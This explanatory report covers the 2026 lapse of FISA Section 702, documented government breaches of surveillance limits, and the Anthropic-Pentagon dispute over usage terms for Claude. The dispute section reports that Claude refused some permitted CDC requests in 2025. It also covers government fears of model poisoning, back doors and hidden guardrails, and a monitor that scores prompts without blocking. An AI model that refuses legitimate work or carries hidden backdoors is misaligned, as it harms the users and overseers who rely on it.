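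That conclusion may be right, but it rests on press accounts of a document the public cannot read. Senators Tom Cotton and Mark Warner, the senior Republican and Democrat on the Senate intelligence committee, asked the government to publish the court's order within 15 days, in a letter that Senator Ron Wyden read into the record on 30 April. The government did not, and *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026), a news report of 4 December, describes the order as still unpublished. The oversight board's staff report of April 2026 does not settle whether the conclusion is right either, because it assesses the procedures the court approved in 2025.

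### The case that the reforms are working

The board's staff argue that RISAA has improved both privacy and compliance. At least three people now review each US-person query that the FBI identifies, one before the search and two after it. Justice Department audits found 98.66 per cent of these searches fully compliant in the law's first year. The audits counted paperwork and approval errors as well as failures to meet the three-part standard, which 99.3 per cent of the searches met. In September 2023 the FBI extended its requirement for attorney approval to all batch searches, which has left only a few violations of that kind. The FBI reported that every violation it reviewed between June 2023 and November 2024 arose from a real investigation.

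The staff also argue that the programme is valuable and that the rules may already discourage useful searches. Section 702 information from the NSA appeared in 63 per cent of the articles in the President's Daily Brief in 2025. The staff write that in 2023, searches for an American helped the FBI disrupt a possible attack on infrastructure less than a month after it first identified the suspect. Justice Department officials suggested that forms, repeated audits and fear of discipline may lead personnel to skip searches they ought to make. Neither the department nor the FBI has studied how often this happens. The fall from 119,383 terms to 7,413 is hard to interpret because it may reflect fewer proper searches as well as fewer improper ones.

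### The case for a warrant

Critics reply that the people approving and auditing these searches all work for the executive branch. The Brennan Center wants agents to obtain a warrant, or an individual order from the FISA Court, before they read an American's messages. The government can collect these messages without a warrant only because its target is a foreigner abroad. To target the American, it would have to show a judge probable cause. But a later search for the American's name can produce some of the same messages without any judge considering that person.

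*United States v. Hasbajrami* tested this argument. Agron Hasbajrami, a Brooklyn resident, had pleaded guilty to attempting to support terrorists, and later learned that some of the evidence came from Section 702. In 2019 a federal appeals court in New York upheld the incidental collection, as two other appeals courts have done. But it treated searches of the stored messages as separate from the collection, requiring their own justification under the Fourth Amendment, and sent the case back to the trial court. In December 2024 the trial judge, LaShann DeArcy Hall, ruled that the FBI's warrantless searches had violated the amendment. She still refused to exclude the evidence, because the agents had relied in good faith on the rules of the time.

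The FISA Court instead asks whether the programme as a whole is reasonable, considering the limits on targeting, searching and sharing together, and does not require each search to qualify for an exception to the warrant rule. The disagreement matters because the FISA Court approves the procedures agencies follow every day, while a defendant like Hasbajrami can challenge a search only if prosecutors disclose it.

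Supporters of the current system object that a warrant would come too late or be impossible to get. The FBI often searches for an American's information to check a tip, before it has anything like probable cause. It also searches for information about possible victims, who are not suspected of anything, such as a company that foreign hackers may have broken into. The fact sheet lists 786 victim searches in 2025 and 3,934 searches for targets or subjects of investigations. Congress could exempt searches for victims or consenting people from a warrant requirement, though officials would then decide who counted as a victim.

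The number of warrants might be manageable. According to the fact sheet, between 28 and 38 per cent of US-person queries in 2024 and 2025 returned any Section 702 information. If agents needed a warrant only to open results, not to run the search, a year like 2025 would produce at most about 2,100 to 2,800 applications. That is still a heavy load for investigators who must act quickly. Requiring a warrant before every search, as more than 25 civil society groups requested in November 2026, would produce far more.

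Past experience suggests that a warrant rule would need technical support. In 2018 Congress required the FBI to get an order from the FISA Court before reading the results of certain searches for evidence of ordinary crime. By September 2023 the FBI had never applied for one, although the government had reported a handful of cases in which it should have. The filter tools pose the same problem, because agents will not apply for a warrant if they do not realise they are making a search and their software does not flag it. The rule would be harder to overlook if every tool that could reach the data required a judge's digital signature before running a search.

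A warrant rule would do nothing for foreigners abroad, whose messages agencies could still collect and search as before.

### The lapse of June 2026

In April 2024, a House amendment to require a warrant failed on a tied vote of 212 to 212. The dispute returned when RISAA's two-year term ran out. Congress had postponed expiry to 12 June 2026, but on 5 June a procedural vote to extend the law failed in the Senate, with seven Republicans joining the Democrats, according to CBS News' *Senate fails to extend FISA surveillance program as deadline nears* (2026). On 11 June the House failed to pass a short extension, as Roll Call's *House vote puts surveillance authority on path to lapse* (2026) reported, and the statute expired the next day.

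Collection continues because a transition clause keeps any existing order, authorisation or directive in force until its own expiry date, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026). Lawmakers and congressional aides say that the FISA Court approved a one-year certification in March 2026, and the Brennan Center calculates that collection can therefore continue until 17 March 2027. The rules on searches and the court's oversight continue for as long as collection does.

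Companies have little room to refuse in the meantime. They can challenge an order before the FISA Court, but the court can hold them in contempt if they disobey its rulings. The law also still protects companies that comply from customer lawsuits. The court ruled on a similar question in 2008, holding that a company still had to obey an order issued before the temporary 2007 statute lapsed.

Congress may yet restore the law, as the Director of National Intelligence, the Attorney General and the CIA director asked it to do in November 2026. *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) reported a plan to attach the renewal to the annual defence bill before the newly elected Congress takes office. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House intelligence committee and a supporter of Section 702, warned that lawmakers would otherwise pass "a very different 702"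 in early 2027. As of 18 November, negotiators had not settled whether the defence bill would include the renewal. *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026) reported that Wyden, who opposes renewal without major reforms, said real change had never felt so close.

If Congress does nothing, once the current certification expires the government will generally need a separate court order for each target, based on probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent. Many current targets might not meet that test. In June, Cotton and Chuck Grassley, who chairs the Senate judiciary committee, urged the administration to look for other ways to collect the same intelligence and, if necessary, to draft an executive order authorising surveillance to fill the gap.

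## How often governments have broken or bypassed legal limits

An executive order that filled the gap left by a lapsed surveillance statute would have a partial precedent. In October 2001 President Bush authorised the NSA to intercept international calls and emails between people in the United States and suspected terrorists abroad, without the court orders required by the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act. The White House did not ask Congress to amend the act, and its lawyers decided in secret that the president could proceed without an amendment.

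Governments have broken or bypassed other legal limits when staff made mistakes, when an agency used someone else's access or bought data it could not demand, or when officials acted openly until a court stopped them. Exact counts exist for some of these cases, but they are hard to convert into a rate.

### Secret readings of the law

One lawyer, John Yoo of the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, wrote the early opinions on the 2001 programme. That office tells the executive branch what the law permits, and officials treat its opinions as binding. Yoo argued that Congress had not clearly tried to restrict the president's power to order warrantless surveillance for national security. That is hard to accept, because the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act let the president go without court orders for only fifteen days after a declaration of war.

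The *New York Times* revealed the interception in December 2005. In 2009 the inspectors general of five agencies criticised the legal opinions, according to the National Security Archive's *National Security Inspectors General Release Critique of Warrantless Surveillance Program* (2009). The Office of Nancy Pelosi's *IGs' Report on President Bush's Warrantless Surveillance Program* (2009) reports their findings that the programme had received too little legal review at the start and that its effectiveness was unclear.

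The NSA also began collecting Americans' phone records in bulk after the 2001 attacks. The records contained the numbers, times and lengths of calls, but not what callers said. The programme ran on executive authority alone until May 2006, when the FISA Court approved it under Section 215 of the Patriot Act, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse. Judges then renewed it about every 90 days. Section 215 let the FBI obtain "any tangible thing" relevant to an authorised investigation. The government argued that all the records were relevant because analysts needed the whole set to find the few that mattered. The court accepted this argument in secret, so few people reading Section 215 would have guessed that it covered their own calls.

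The court allowed analysts to search the records only for numbers that they had specific grounds to link to a terrorist group, a standard called "reasonable, articulable suspicion". The Department of Justice (2009) told the court that its lawyers had attended a briefing at the NSA in January 2009 that covered a tool called the alert list. Every day the tool compared incoming phone records with a list of numbers that interested counterterrorism analysts, and notified them of any match. Only 1,935 of the 17,835 numbers on the list met the standard, according to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *Order* (2009). The NSA had therefore been checking thousands of unapproved numbers against Americans' call records every day since May 2006.

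The NSA said some staff thought the condition applied only to "archived" data, and that incoming records had not yet been archived. Judge Reggie Walton replied that this explanation "strains credulity". Since the NSA chose when to archive a record, this reading would have let the agency decide whether the condition applied.

The government had also misinformed the court. In its first report, in August 2006, it said that every foreign number on a list of 3,980 numbers met the standard, and it gave similar descriptions in later reports until December 2008. According to the NSA, an agency lawyer had drafted the description and asked colleagues to check it, but nobody corrected it. The agency also said that no single person had understood how the whole system worked.

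Software fixes did not solve the problem. Over five days in April 2008, 31 analysts searched the phone records for 2,373 unapproved foreign numbers without realising which database they were searching. The NSA then changed the search tool so that analysts had to turn on access to the phone records. One analyst never installed the new version, and two others searched for 280 unapproved numbers after the change. In February 2009 engineers found another tool that had been searching with unapproved numbers since 2006. Walton doubted that safeguards designed to fix known faults would prevent new ones, and concluded that the court's rules had "never functioned effectively".

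Walton still let the collection continue, because the government had sworn that it was vital. His order barred analysts from using the records without the court's approval in each case, except to meet an imminent threat to life. He was not impressed by the government's evidence of the programme's value, which was 275 reports to the FBI and three new preliminary investigations in almost three years. By the end of October 2009, the court was again allowing trained analysts to search the records and share results, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse.

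### Mistakes and carelessness

The NSA counted 2,776 compliance incidents in the year to March 2012, according to an internal audit (NSA, 2012) that Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, gave journalists in 2013. Adding up the audit's quarterly charts shows that 1,904 of these incidents, or 69 per cent, involved "roamers", foreign targets whose phones become active in the United States, where the NSA needs different legal authority. The auditors called these incidents largely unpreventable, because the agency often cannot know that a target is about to travel.

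Another 331 incidents, about 12 per cent, were improper database searches. Analysts made 115 of these in the last quarter, using terms that were too broad in 55 cases and mistyping something in 17. *NSA broke privacy rules thousands of times per year, audit finds* (Gellman, 2013) describes a similar mistake from 2008, recorded in a separate NSA review. A programming error confused Washington's area code, 202, with Egypt's dialling code, 20, so the NSA intercepted a "large number" of calls from the US capital.

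In the NSA's *Press Briefing* (2013), its compliance director, John DeLong, told reporters that none of the audited incidents was wilful. Deliberate abuse was listed separately. In September 2013 the NSA's inspector general told Senator Chuck Grassley of 12 substantiated cases of intentional misuse since 2003. In several, employees had looked up their partners. Some cases came to light only because the employee confessed.

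The FBI has missed errors in its use of national security letters, which order phone companies, banks and credit agencies to hand over customers' records without a judge's approval. It used them to make more than 192,000 requests from 2003 to 2006, often several in one letter. The Justice Department's inspector general, Glenn Fine, examined 293 letters and found 22 possible breaches of the rules, according to a press report in the National Whistleblower Center's *Frequent Errors In FBI's Secret Records Requests* (2018).

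The FBI then reviewed a random tenth of the relevant case files and found a violation rate of 9.43 per cent, against 7.5 per cent in the inspector general's sample, according to Fine (2008), *The FBI's Use of National Security Letters and Section 215 Orders*. FBI inspectors found at least 640 possible violations, which suggests up to 6,400 in all. Bureau policy required agents to report possible violations to headquarters, but they had reported fewer than 2 per cent of the 640. The review probably understated the problem, because inspectors could not find the records obtained through many of the letters.

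Some of the errors began when companies sent the FBI more than it had asked for. The FBI's use of more than 700 "exigent letters" is harder to excuse. The letters contained inaccurate statements, and the FBI used them to obtain phone records from three companies without the national security letters that the law required. Field office lawyers might have stopped some of the abuses, but some hesitated to question letters that their bosses wanted to send.

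Britain's security service, MI5, kept intercepted material in a computer system without properly reviewing and deleting it. The law required MI5 to destroy each copy once there were no longer grounds to keep it. The Investigatory Powers Tribunal's *(1) Liberty, (2) Privacy International* (2023) found serious failings from late 2014 that needed urgent action by MI5's board. An internal paper compared much of the system to the "wild west", and another, from March 2017, concluded that MI5 could not assure outsiders that it was handling information lawfully. MI5 did not report the problems to the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, the judge who oversees it, until February 2019.

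Meanwhile MI5 kept applying for warrants. Home secretaries acted unlawfully from December 2016 to April 2019 by approving them without adequate inquiries, according to the government's summary of the ruling, which Parallel Parliament (2023) reproduces. The tribunal refused to quash the warrants or order MI5 to delete the material it had obtained, because either step would damage national security and MI5 had kept only a small proportion of it too long. It also declined to blame any individual. The tribunal publicly found that the claimants had been right, and it cited the commissioner's 2019 intervention as an effective remedy.

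### Borrowing access

A rule usually binds a particular agency, so staff can turn to one it does not cover. San Francisco banned its police from using facial recognition in 2019. MacMillan (2024) found that officers there and in Austin, Texas, had asked police in neighbouring towns to run suspects' photographs through their systems. San Francisco's officers made at least five such requests, none of which produced a match, according to The Washington Post. FindBiometrics' *Police Circumvent FRT Bans by Asking Neighbors for Help* reported that Austin's officers made at least 13 from 2020 onwards.

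The San Francisco department later admitted to six breaches and blamed two officers for most of them. Biometric Update's *San Francisco police hit with lawsuit over facial recognition use* reports that the advocacy group Secure Justice sued, arguing that the practice was more widespread. The city imposed no penalty. In March 2024 its voters passed Proposition E, which loosened the city's wider rules on police surveillance, a change that 48 Hills' *What happened to SF's privacy culture?* (2026) criticizes.

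Networks of licence plate readers make it much easier for police to use another agency's data, because they don't have to ask a colleague there to run the search. Roadside cameras photograph passing cars and record each plate with the time and place. Police departments that use the same vendor can open their records to one another, so an officer in one state can trace a car through another. California law forbids its police to share this data with federal or out-of-state agencies. In September 2025 the digital-rights group EFF accused San Francisco's police of breaking that law by giving agencies outside California direct access. Reporters had found that those agencies marked at least 19 of their searches as related to federal immigration enforcement.

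*Leaving the Door Wide Open*, an October 2025 study by the University of Washington's Center for Human Rights, examined how police in Washington state use Flock Safety cameras. At least eight departments had shared their records directly with the US Border Patrol that year, and the Border Patrol had apparently searched the records of at least ten departments that had not agreed to it. In other cases, local police searched on behalf of immigration officers. Researchers can identify these searches mainly from the reason an officer typed in, so a search labeled only "investigation" would not appear in the count.

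### Buying instead of asking

Since *Carpenter*, police generally need a warrant to make a phone company hand over a customer's location history. But many phone apps collect location data, and brokers sell it to anyone who pays. Techdirt, a technology news site, describes police buying it to avoid the warrant requirement. Government lawyers argue that *Carpenter* applies only when the government compels disclosure, so it can buy the data without a warrant. The Defense Intelligence Agency took this position in a 2021 memo to Senator Wyden. The memo disclosed that agency staff had searched purchased location data on American phones five times in two and a half years.

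Agencies have not always followed the rules that do apply to buying data. In 2023 the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general reported that three of the department's agencies, including the immigration service ICE, had used purchased location data without completing legally required privacy assessments. In April 2024 the House passed a bill that would have required a court order for such purchases, but the Senate did not take it up. Until a court or Congress rejects the government's view that it can buy this data without a court order, the purchases themselves count as a bypass of legal limits rather than a violation.

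### Breaking a rule in the open

US law has strictly protected tax records since 1976, when Congress reacted to the Nixon White House's attempts to use them against opponents. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) may give another agency a taxpayer's address for some criminal investigations, but only if the request already includes the person's name and address. In April 2025 the IRS publicly agreed to share addresses with ICE. ICE then requested addresses for about 1.28 million people, and in August the IRS sent it about 47,000.

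In November 2025 Colleen Kollar-Kotelly, a federal judge in Washington, ruled that the IRS's sharing of taxpayer data with ICE was unlawful and suspended it. The IRS later admitted in court that it had sent addresses to ICE even when ICE had not properly included an address in its request. In February 2026 Kollar-Kotelly concluded that the IRS had broken the law about 42,695 times, or in roughly nine in ten of the disclosures. That same month, an appeals court in a separate case declined to block the agreement between the two agencies.

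Deliberately disclosing tax records is a crime punishable by up to five years in prison, but the federal prosecutors who would bring such a case answer to the administration that ordered the sharing. In the deterrence model above, the penalty S is large, but its probability p is close to zero.

### What "how often" can mean

The best-documented cases measure different things.

| Case | Breaches counted | Share of the activity | How outsiders learned of it |
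|---|---|---|---|
| NSA alert list, January 2009 | 15,900 unapproved numbers | 89% of the list | Justice Department lawyers discussed it at an NSA briefing |
| NSA incidents, year to March 2012 | 2,776 | Unknown | Snowden leaked the audit |
| FBI national security letters, 2003–2006 | At least 640 in a one-tenth sample | 9.43% | Congress ordered a review |
| MI5 data storage, 2014–2019 | No count | A "small proportion" of the material | MI5 told the commissioner, after years of delay |
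| San Francisco face searches, from 2019 | 6 | Unknown | Journalists reviewed police documents |
| Tax addresses sent to ICE, August 2025 | About 42,695 | About 90% | The IRS admitted errors during a lawsuit |

The error rate depends heavily on the denominator. DeLong compared about 100 mistaken searches with the 20 million that the NSA ran each month, and got a rate of 0.0005 per cent. The rate would have been lower if he had counted three months of searches, the period the audit's figure covered. The blog emptywheel looked only at the phone-records database, where the NSA had searched for fewer than 300 phone numbers in 2012, and estimated an error rate of between 8 and 32 per cent. That estimate is rough because it compares errors with phone numbers rather than with searches. According to a reporter on the call, DeLong would say only that the database's error rate was below 30 per cent,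 a ceiling 60,000 times the rate he had given for the whole agency.

Incidents also vary widely in size. The 2012 audit describes one in which the NSA had kept 3,032 files of call records, each covering many calls, beyond the five-year limit. A mistyped search that returned nothing might count as an incident too. The audit covered only sites in the Washington area, and Gellman found no reliable way to work out how many Americans the incidents affected.

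Auditors also measure compliance with the law as the government interprets it. In 2012, they treated a search of the NSA's bulk phone records as proper if the analyst followed the FISA Court's rules. In 2015, a federal appeals court in New York ruled that Section 215 had never authorised the bulk collection of those records. Under that ruling, every search used records that the NSA should not have had, so an error rate of 8 per cent becomes 100 per cent. A review can also miss a breach by looking in the wrong place. Fine told Congress in 2008 that a review of the FBI had found no illegal use of Section 215 orders in 2006, but the NSA had broken the terms of a Section 215 order every day for more than half of that year.

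The letters are unusual because they allow an estimate of how many violations go unreported. If agents reported fewer than one in fifty, the FBI's tally gave almost no idea of the true number. That proportion may differ elsewhere. The NSA's software found 64 per cent of the incidents in the last quarter of its audit, mostly by detecting foreign phones that had entered the United States. Few systems could as easily detect an analyst who ran a technically correct search for an improper reason.

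An increase in reported violations may also reflect better detection. FBI staff reported 26 possible violations involving national security letters from 2003 to 2005 and 84 in 2006 alone. Glenn Fine, the Justice Department's inspector general, attributed the increase largely to training and to the attention his office's review had drawn. The NSA quadrupled its oversight staff after 2009, and the number of incidents it recorded rose. If an agency reports no violations, its staff may be following the rules, or it may have no auditors to find violations.

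Overseers usually rely on what the agency tells them. The chief judge of the FISA Court acknowledged in 2013 that the court had limited ability to police the agencies, according to Nextgov's *Leaked NSA Audit Found Agency Broke Privacy Rules 'Thousands' of Times* (2013). The NSA recorded 865 incidents in the first quarter of 2012 but described only 163 in detail to the president's Intelligence Oversight Board, according to emptywheel's *The NSA's Funny Numbers, Again*, although blacked-out passages may describe more. MI5 gave false evidence to two British courts in a case about an alleged informant known as X. An MI5 official had told a journalist that X was an informant, and the High Court learned of the disclosure only because the journalist produced notes and recordings. An official inquiry found "serious and systemic failures" at MI5, according to IPCO's *Investigatory Powers Commissioner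 publishes report into Agent X Investigation* (2026).

These cases show that breaches can continue for years in programmes that judges, ministers or inspectors regularly review. The alert list lasted almost three years under a court that renewed its orders about every 90 days. MI5's inspectors reported a good level of compliance after a visit in November 2014, eight days after an internal document had recorded the first major problem. The tribunal did not find that MI5 had misled the inspectors. The cases cannot show how often governments break the law overall, because they were investigated after something had gone wrong.

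### Which rights change behaviour

*How Constitutional Rights Matter* (2020), by the law professors Adam Chilton and Mila Versteeg, compares the rights that constitutions promise with how governments behave, using statistics from around the world, survey experiments and case studies. It finds that adding a right such as free speech or freedom from torture to a constitution does little on average to improve a government's conduct. However, rights to practise a religion, form a trade union or found a political party do tend to go with better conduct.

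Chilton and Versteeg argue that churches, unions and parties already have members, money and leaders who notice a violation and can make it politically costly. A person whom the police silence or beat often has no such organisation to turn to. Even organised groups may lose to a determined government, so Chilton and Versteeg compare such groups' rights to speed bumps, which slow repression without stopping it. The correlations across countries are not conclusive, because a country with powerful unions may be more likely both to write down union rights and to respect them. The book also deals with constitutions, while most of the limits in this report come from statutes and court orders.

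The argument still seems to fit surveillance well. Privacy belongs to individuals, and most people under secret surveillance never find out. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), the US Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to Section 702 because the lawyers, journalists and human rights groups who brought it could not show that the government had intercepted their messages. Organisations have had more success where they could get evidence or where the rules did not require proof of personal harm. The campaign groups Liberty and Privacy International brought the MI5 case, and a taxpayers' rights group led the case against the IRS.

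### Where the law held

In March 2004 Jack Goldsmith, the new head of the office where Yoo had worked, concluded that part of the warrantless programme lacked legal support. James Comey, acting for the attorney general, who was in hospital, refused to certify the programme. Bush renewed it without the Justice Department's approval, then agreed to change it after Comey and the FBI director, Robert Mueller, prepared to resign. No judge or member of the public was involved. The law restrained the president because senior officials refused to sign and their resignations would have been hard to explain in an election year.

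San Francisco's ban on facial recognition also had some effect, despite police requests to neighbouring forces. The city's police watched a protest march through a network of private cameras without the approval that its surveillance law required. But the ban stopped them from scanning marchers' faces, according to ACLU of Northern California's *The Fight Against Surveillance in San Francisco*. The ACLU campaigned for the ban, so it has an interest in the claim. Still, it is easier to send one suspect's photograph to another force than to identify a crowd that way. Because the ban kept the software out of the department, it worked somewhat like a technical limit.

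Snowden's leaks revealed the bulk collection of phone records in June 2013, and the NSA ended it in November 2015. In 2014 the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board concluded that the programme was illegal and had made no concrete difference in any investigation of a threat to the United States. The appeals court's ruling followed in May 2015, but the judges did not order the NSA to stop, because Section 215 was due to expire on 1 June and Congress was already debating it. Because of the expiry date, the programme's supporters needed a new vote to keep it. On 2 June Congress passed the USA Freedom Act, which banned bulk collection.

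The new law left the records with the phone companies. To get any, the NSA had to obtain a court order for a specific number, and could then receive the records of that number's contacts and of their contacts. Since it no longer held everyone's call records, it could not check them all against an alert list. Even so, in 2017 it received 534 million call records from orders on 40 targets. In 2018 it announced that companies had sent it some records it had no right to receive. It could not separate these from the rest, so it deleted every call record it had obtained under the act. The NSA stopped using the system soon afterwards, and Congress let the authority expire in March 2020.

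## Contract terms on government use of AI models

A company that sells an AI model to a government can set a usage policy, contract terms that forbid certain uses of the model even if the law allows them. These terms are a legal limit, like a statute, but the party with an interest in enforcing them does not work for the state. This may help with a weakness of surveillance law, where most of the people who approve and audit searches answer to the government they check. However, the company may know less than any inspector about what its customer is doing, and its main penalty is to stop selling.

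### How a usage policy reaches an agency

A contract normally binds only the parties to it, and an AI company often has no contract with the agency that uses its model. Agencies may buy through a cloud provider, which runs the model on servers that the government has cleared for sensitive data, or through a prime contractor, which builds the model into a larger system. The company writes its usage policy into its agreement with that intermediary and relies on the intermediary to make the agency comply. The Pentagon got Claude this way, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. The Pentagon's platform partners agreed to the usage policy, and Anthropic's part in deployment ended when it handed over the model.

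If an analyst broke the policy by using the model to compile files on thousands of Americans, Anthropic would first have to find out. It would then have to persuade the partner that this counted as mass surveillance, and the partner might not want to upset a large customer. If the partner did nothing, Anthropic could sue it or refuse to supply the next version of the model.

Cutting off a government can also be harder than cutting off a private customer. The US General Services Administration, which buys on behalf of other agencies, has a standard clause for commercial software. Under this clause, a supplier that believes an agency has broken the terms must bring a claim and keep the service running in the meantime.

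Anthropic can detect some breaches of its policy in its commercial service, where its software checks activity as it happens and can sometimes intervene. Claude Gov, the version for national security customers, has a weaker monitor that gives each prompt a risk score but cannot block anything, and Anthropic has no access to the scores. Judge Rita Lin, who heard the California case, found that Anthropic could not see the Pentagon's prompts and had no technical means to enforce the policy, which she called "a purely contractual limit".

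An agency has good reasons to keep its prompts from a vendor, since they could reveal military operations. But the vendor would then learn of a breach of contract only from a leak, a news report or a contractor. In the deterrence model above, the contract adds nothing to C, the cost of bypassing a technical limit, and p is small. The penalty S is roughly the cost of switching to another vendor.

### Two restrictions and a new clause

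By January 2026, Anthropic had loosened its policy for the Pentagon to permit offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. The policy still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which the model selects a target, decides that it meets the conditions for attack and launches the strike without human involvement.

The Pentagon did not at first treat these terms as a security risk. While they were in force, its counterintelligence agency granted Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. In July 2025 the department signed a two-year agreement with the company worth up to $200 million.

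The disagreement began that autumn, when the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and let the department, its contractors and subcontractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and weapons. A section of Hegseth's "any lawful use" memorandum of 9 January 2026, headed "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism", made the demand general policy for the department's AI contracts.

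The limits set by a term of this kind depend on how the government reads the law. Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said in February that the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he noted is illegal, or in weapons that operate without human involvement, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. If so, Anthropic's two clauses would have ruled out little that the department wanted to do.

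But officials have interpreted surveillance law broadly before, as they did to collect phone records in bulk. A vendor that had accepted an "all lawful uses" term would have had no ground to object in the nine years before an appeals court rejected that interpretation. Under the government's current interpretation of the law, the same term would cover analysis of location data that an agency buys from a broker without a warrant.

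Anthropic argued that surveillance law lags behind AI and that Claude was not yet reliable enough to run autonomous weapons, given the consequences of a mistake. Better models could resolve the reliability objection, but the legal one would remain until a legislature acted. In addition to these practical objections, the company told the court that giving up the limits would contradict its "deeply held values".

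### The ultimatum and the designations

From December 2025 until early March 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, traded draft contract language by email with Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering. The emails were polite, but both sides also argued in public. In January, Amodei published a long essay calling for hard limits on AI abuses within democracies. Press reports quoted Hegseth saying the department would not use models "that won't allow you to fight wars".

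Hegseth and Amodei met on 24 February. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said that the department had many other vendors, none of which would ever hold a veto over it. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label that lets the government shut a company out of defence contracts.

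Alternatively, Hegseth said, he might invoke the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without the restrictions. This Korean War statute lets the president require companies to accept and prioritise orders needed for national defence. Hegseth chose the designation instead, so no court has had to decide whether the act allows this.

Amodei refused on 26 February. At 3:47 p.m. the next day, 73 minutes before the deadline, President Donald Trump used social media to order every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. He gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase it out and threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation on X. He also forbade any company that does business with the military to conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic", an order that government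 lawyers later conceded had no basis in statute. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon.

The formal paperwork came afterwards. Michael's four-page risk memo was ready on 2 March, the next working day, and Hegseth signed the determination on 3 March. He relied on 10 U.S.C. § 3252, which concerns the military's national security systems, and the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA), which covers information technology that federal agencies buy. On 4 March, the day Anthropic received notice, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to agreeing on a contract.

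The government also had much more power to punish the company than vice versa. Anthropic estimated that the measures, if they took full effect, could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. More than a hundred of its business customers contacted it because they were worried about the dispute.

### The Pentagon's reasons

Michael mainly objected that Anthropic wanted to restrict the military "beyond what is in the law", which he said would give a private company an "operational veto". He also objected to how exceptions would work. By his account, Anthropic's leaders said at a meeting on 4 December 2025 that the department would have to call the company in real time for permission to cross one of its red lines. A commander could then have to wait for the company's answer during an operation.

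The distrust deepened in January, when an Anthropic executive asked a contractor about the use of Claude in a military operation abroad. Media reports identified the contractor as Palantir and the operation as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Michael wrote that the question raised "material doubts" about whether Anthropic would disable its software. Anthropic suggested that the episode was a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the department before the designation that the company did not object to that use.

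Other reasons concerned the technology. Michael warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or alter its behaviour during combat, that the model might "drift" as the company added new data, and that it could contain hidden biases or back doors. Fortune (2026) reported that government lawyers at a July hearing called AI models "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the department could not properly evaluate them. Lawfare summarised a further fear that Anthropic had built undisclosed guardrails into its products to reflect its private moral views, and that these could endanger troops and civilians. The government pointed out that in 2025 Claude had refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency. The agency had been using the commercial version, and Anthropic worked with it to fix the problem.

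Michael also accused Anthropic of exploiting good-faith negotiations for public relations and of acting "in an increasingly hostile manner through the press". The department argued that declining to buy from Anthropic would not be enough, because Claude could still enter its systems through subcontractors.

Lin found that Anthropic could not access, alter or shut down a Claude Gov model once the Pentagon had deployed it. A deployed model does not change, and a new version replaces it only after the department and its cloud providers have tested and approved the replacement. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) defends the Pentagon, arguing that a vendor creates operational uncertainty when it reserves control over lawful military uses. Any military would worry about a supplier who might interrupt an operation, but Anthropic could not have done so by shutting down a deployed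 model remotely.

By the summer, the government had stopped arguing that Anthropic could interfere in the middle of an operation and relied instead on the narrower risk that the company might secretly "poison" a future version of its model. Lin noted that the Pentagon already tests each model on the kinds of tasks it plans to use it for, and that the government had offered no evidence that these tests would miss such tampering.

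The Pentagon tried to remove two clauses that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing, which suggests that contract terms restrain officials more than the deterrence model predicts. An agency's lawyers may refuse to approve a use that a contract forbids, even if the vendor would never find out. Hegseth may also have objected more to the principle than to any particular restriction.

### Two courts, two statutes

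Anthropic sued on 9 March in two courts, because Congress gave the federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) sole authority to review FASCSA decisions. In April that court declined to pause the FASCSA designation. It weighed what it called a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage how the military obtains AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse. In California, Lin had blocked the other designation and the two social media orders in March.

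Lin issued her final ruling on 27 August and found for Anthropic on all but one of its claims. On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the FASCSA designation by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, and Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

| | California, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
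|---|---|---|
| Statute | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | FASCSA, 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| Who must pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Broadest act covered | To "subvert" a system | To "manipulate" a product |
| Anthropic's control over the model | None after deployment | It shapes each new version through training |
| Why the government acted | To punish public criticism | Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
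| Notice to the company | Had to come first | Could come afterwards |
| Less drastic measures | No sign that Hegseth considered them | He could choose a clean break |
| Outcome | Designation set aside | Designation stands |

Much of the difference comes from the wording of the statutes. Section 3252 covers the risk that an adversary may sabotage a system, "maliciously introduce unwanted function" or otherwise subvert it. Lin read this as aimed at covert acts and hacks, and saw no connection with a company that openly insists on its contract terms. FASCSA has a similar list, but it ends with "manipulate" and includes manipulation that would "deny" a product's function.

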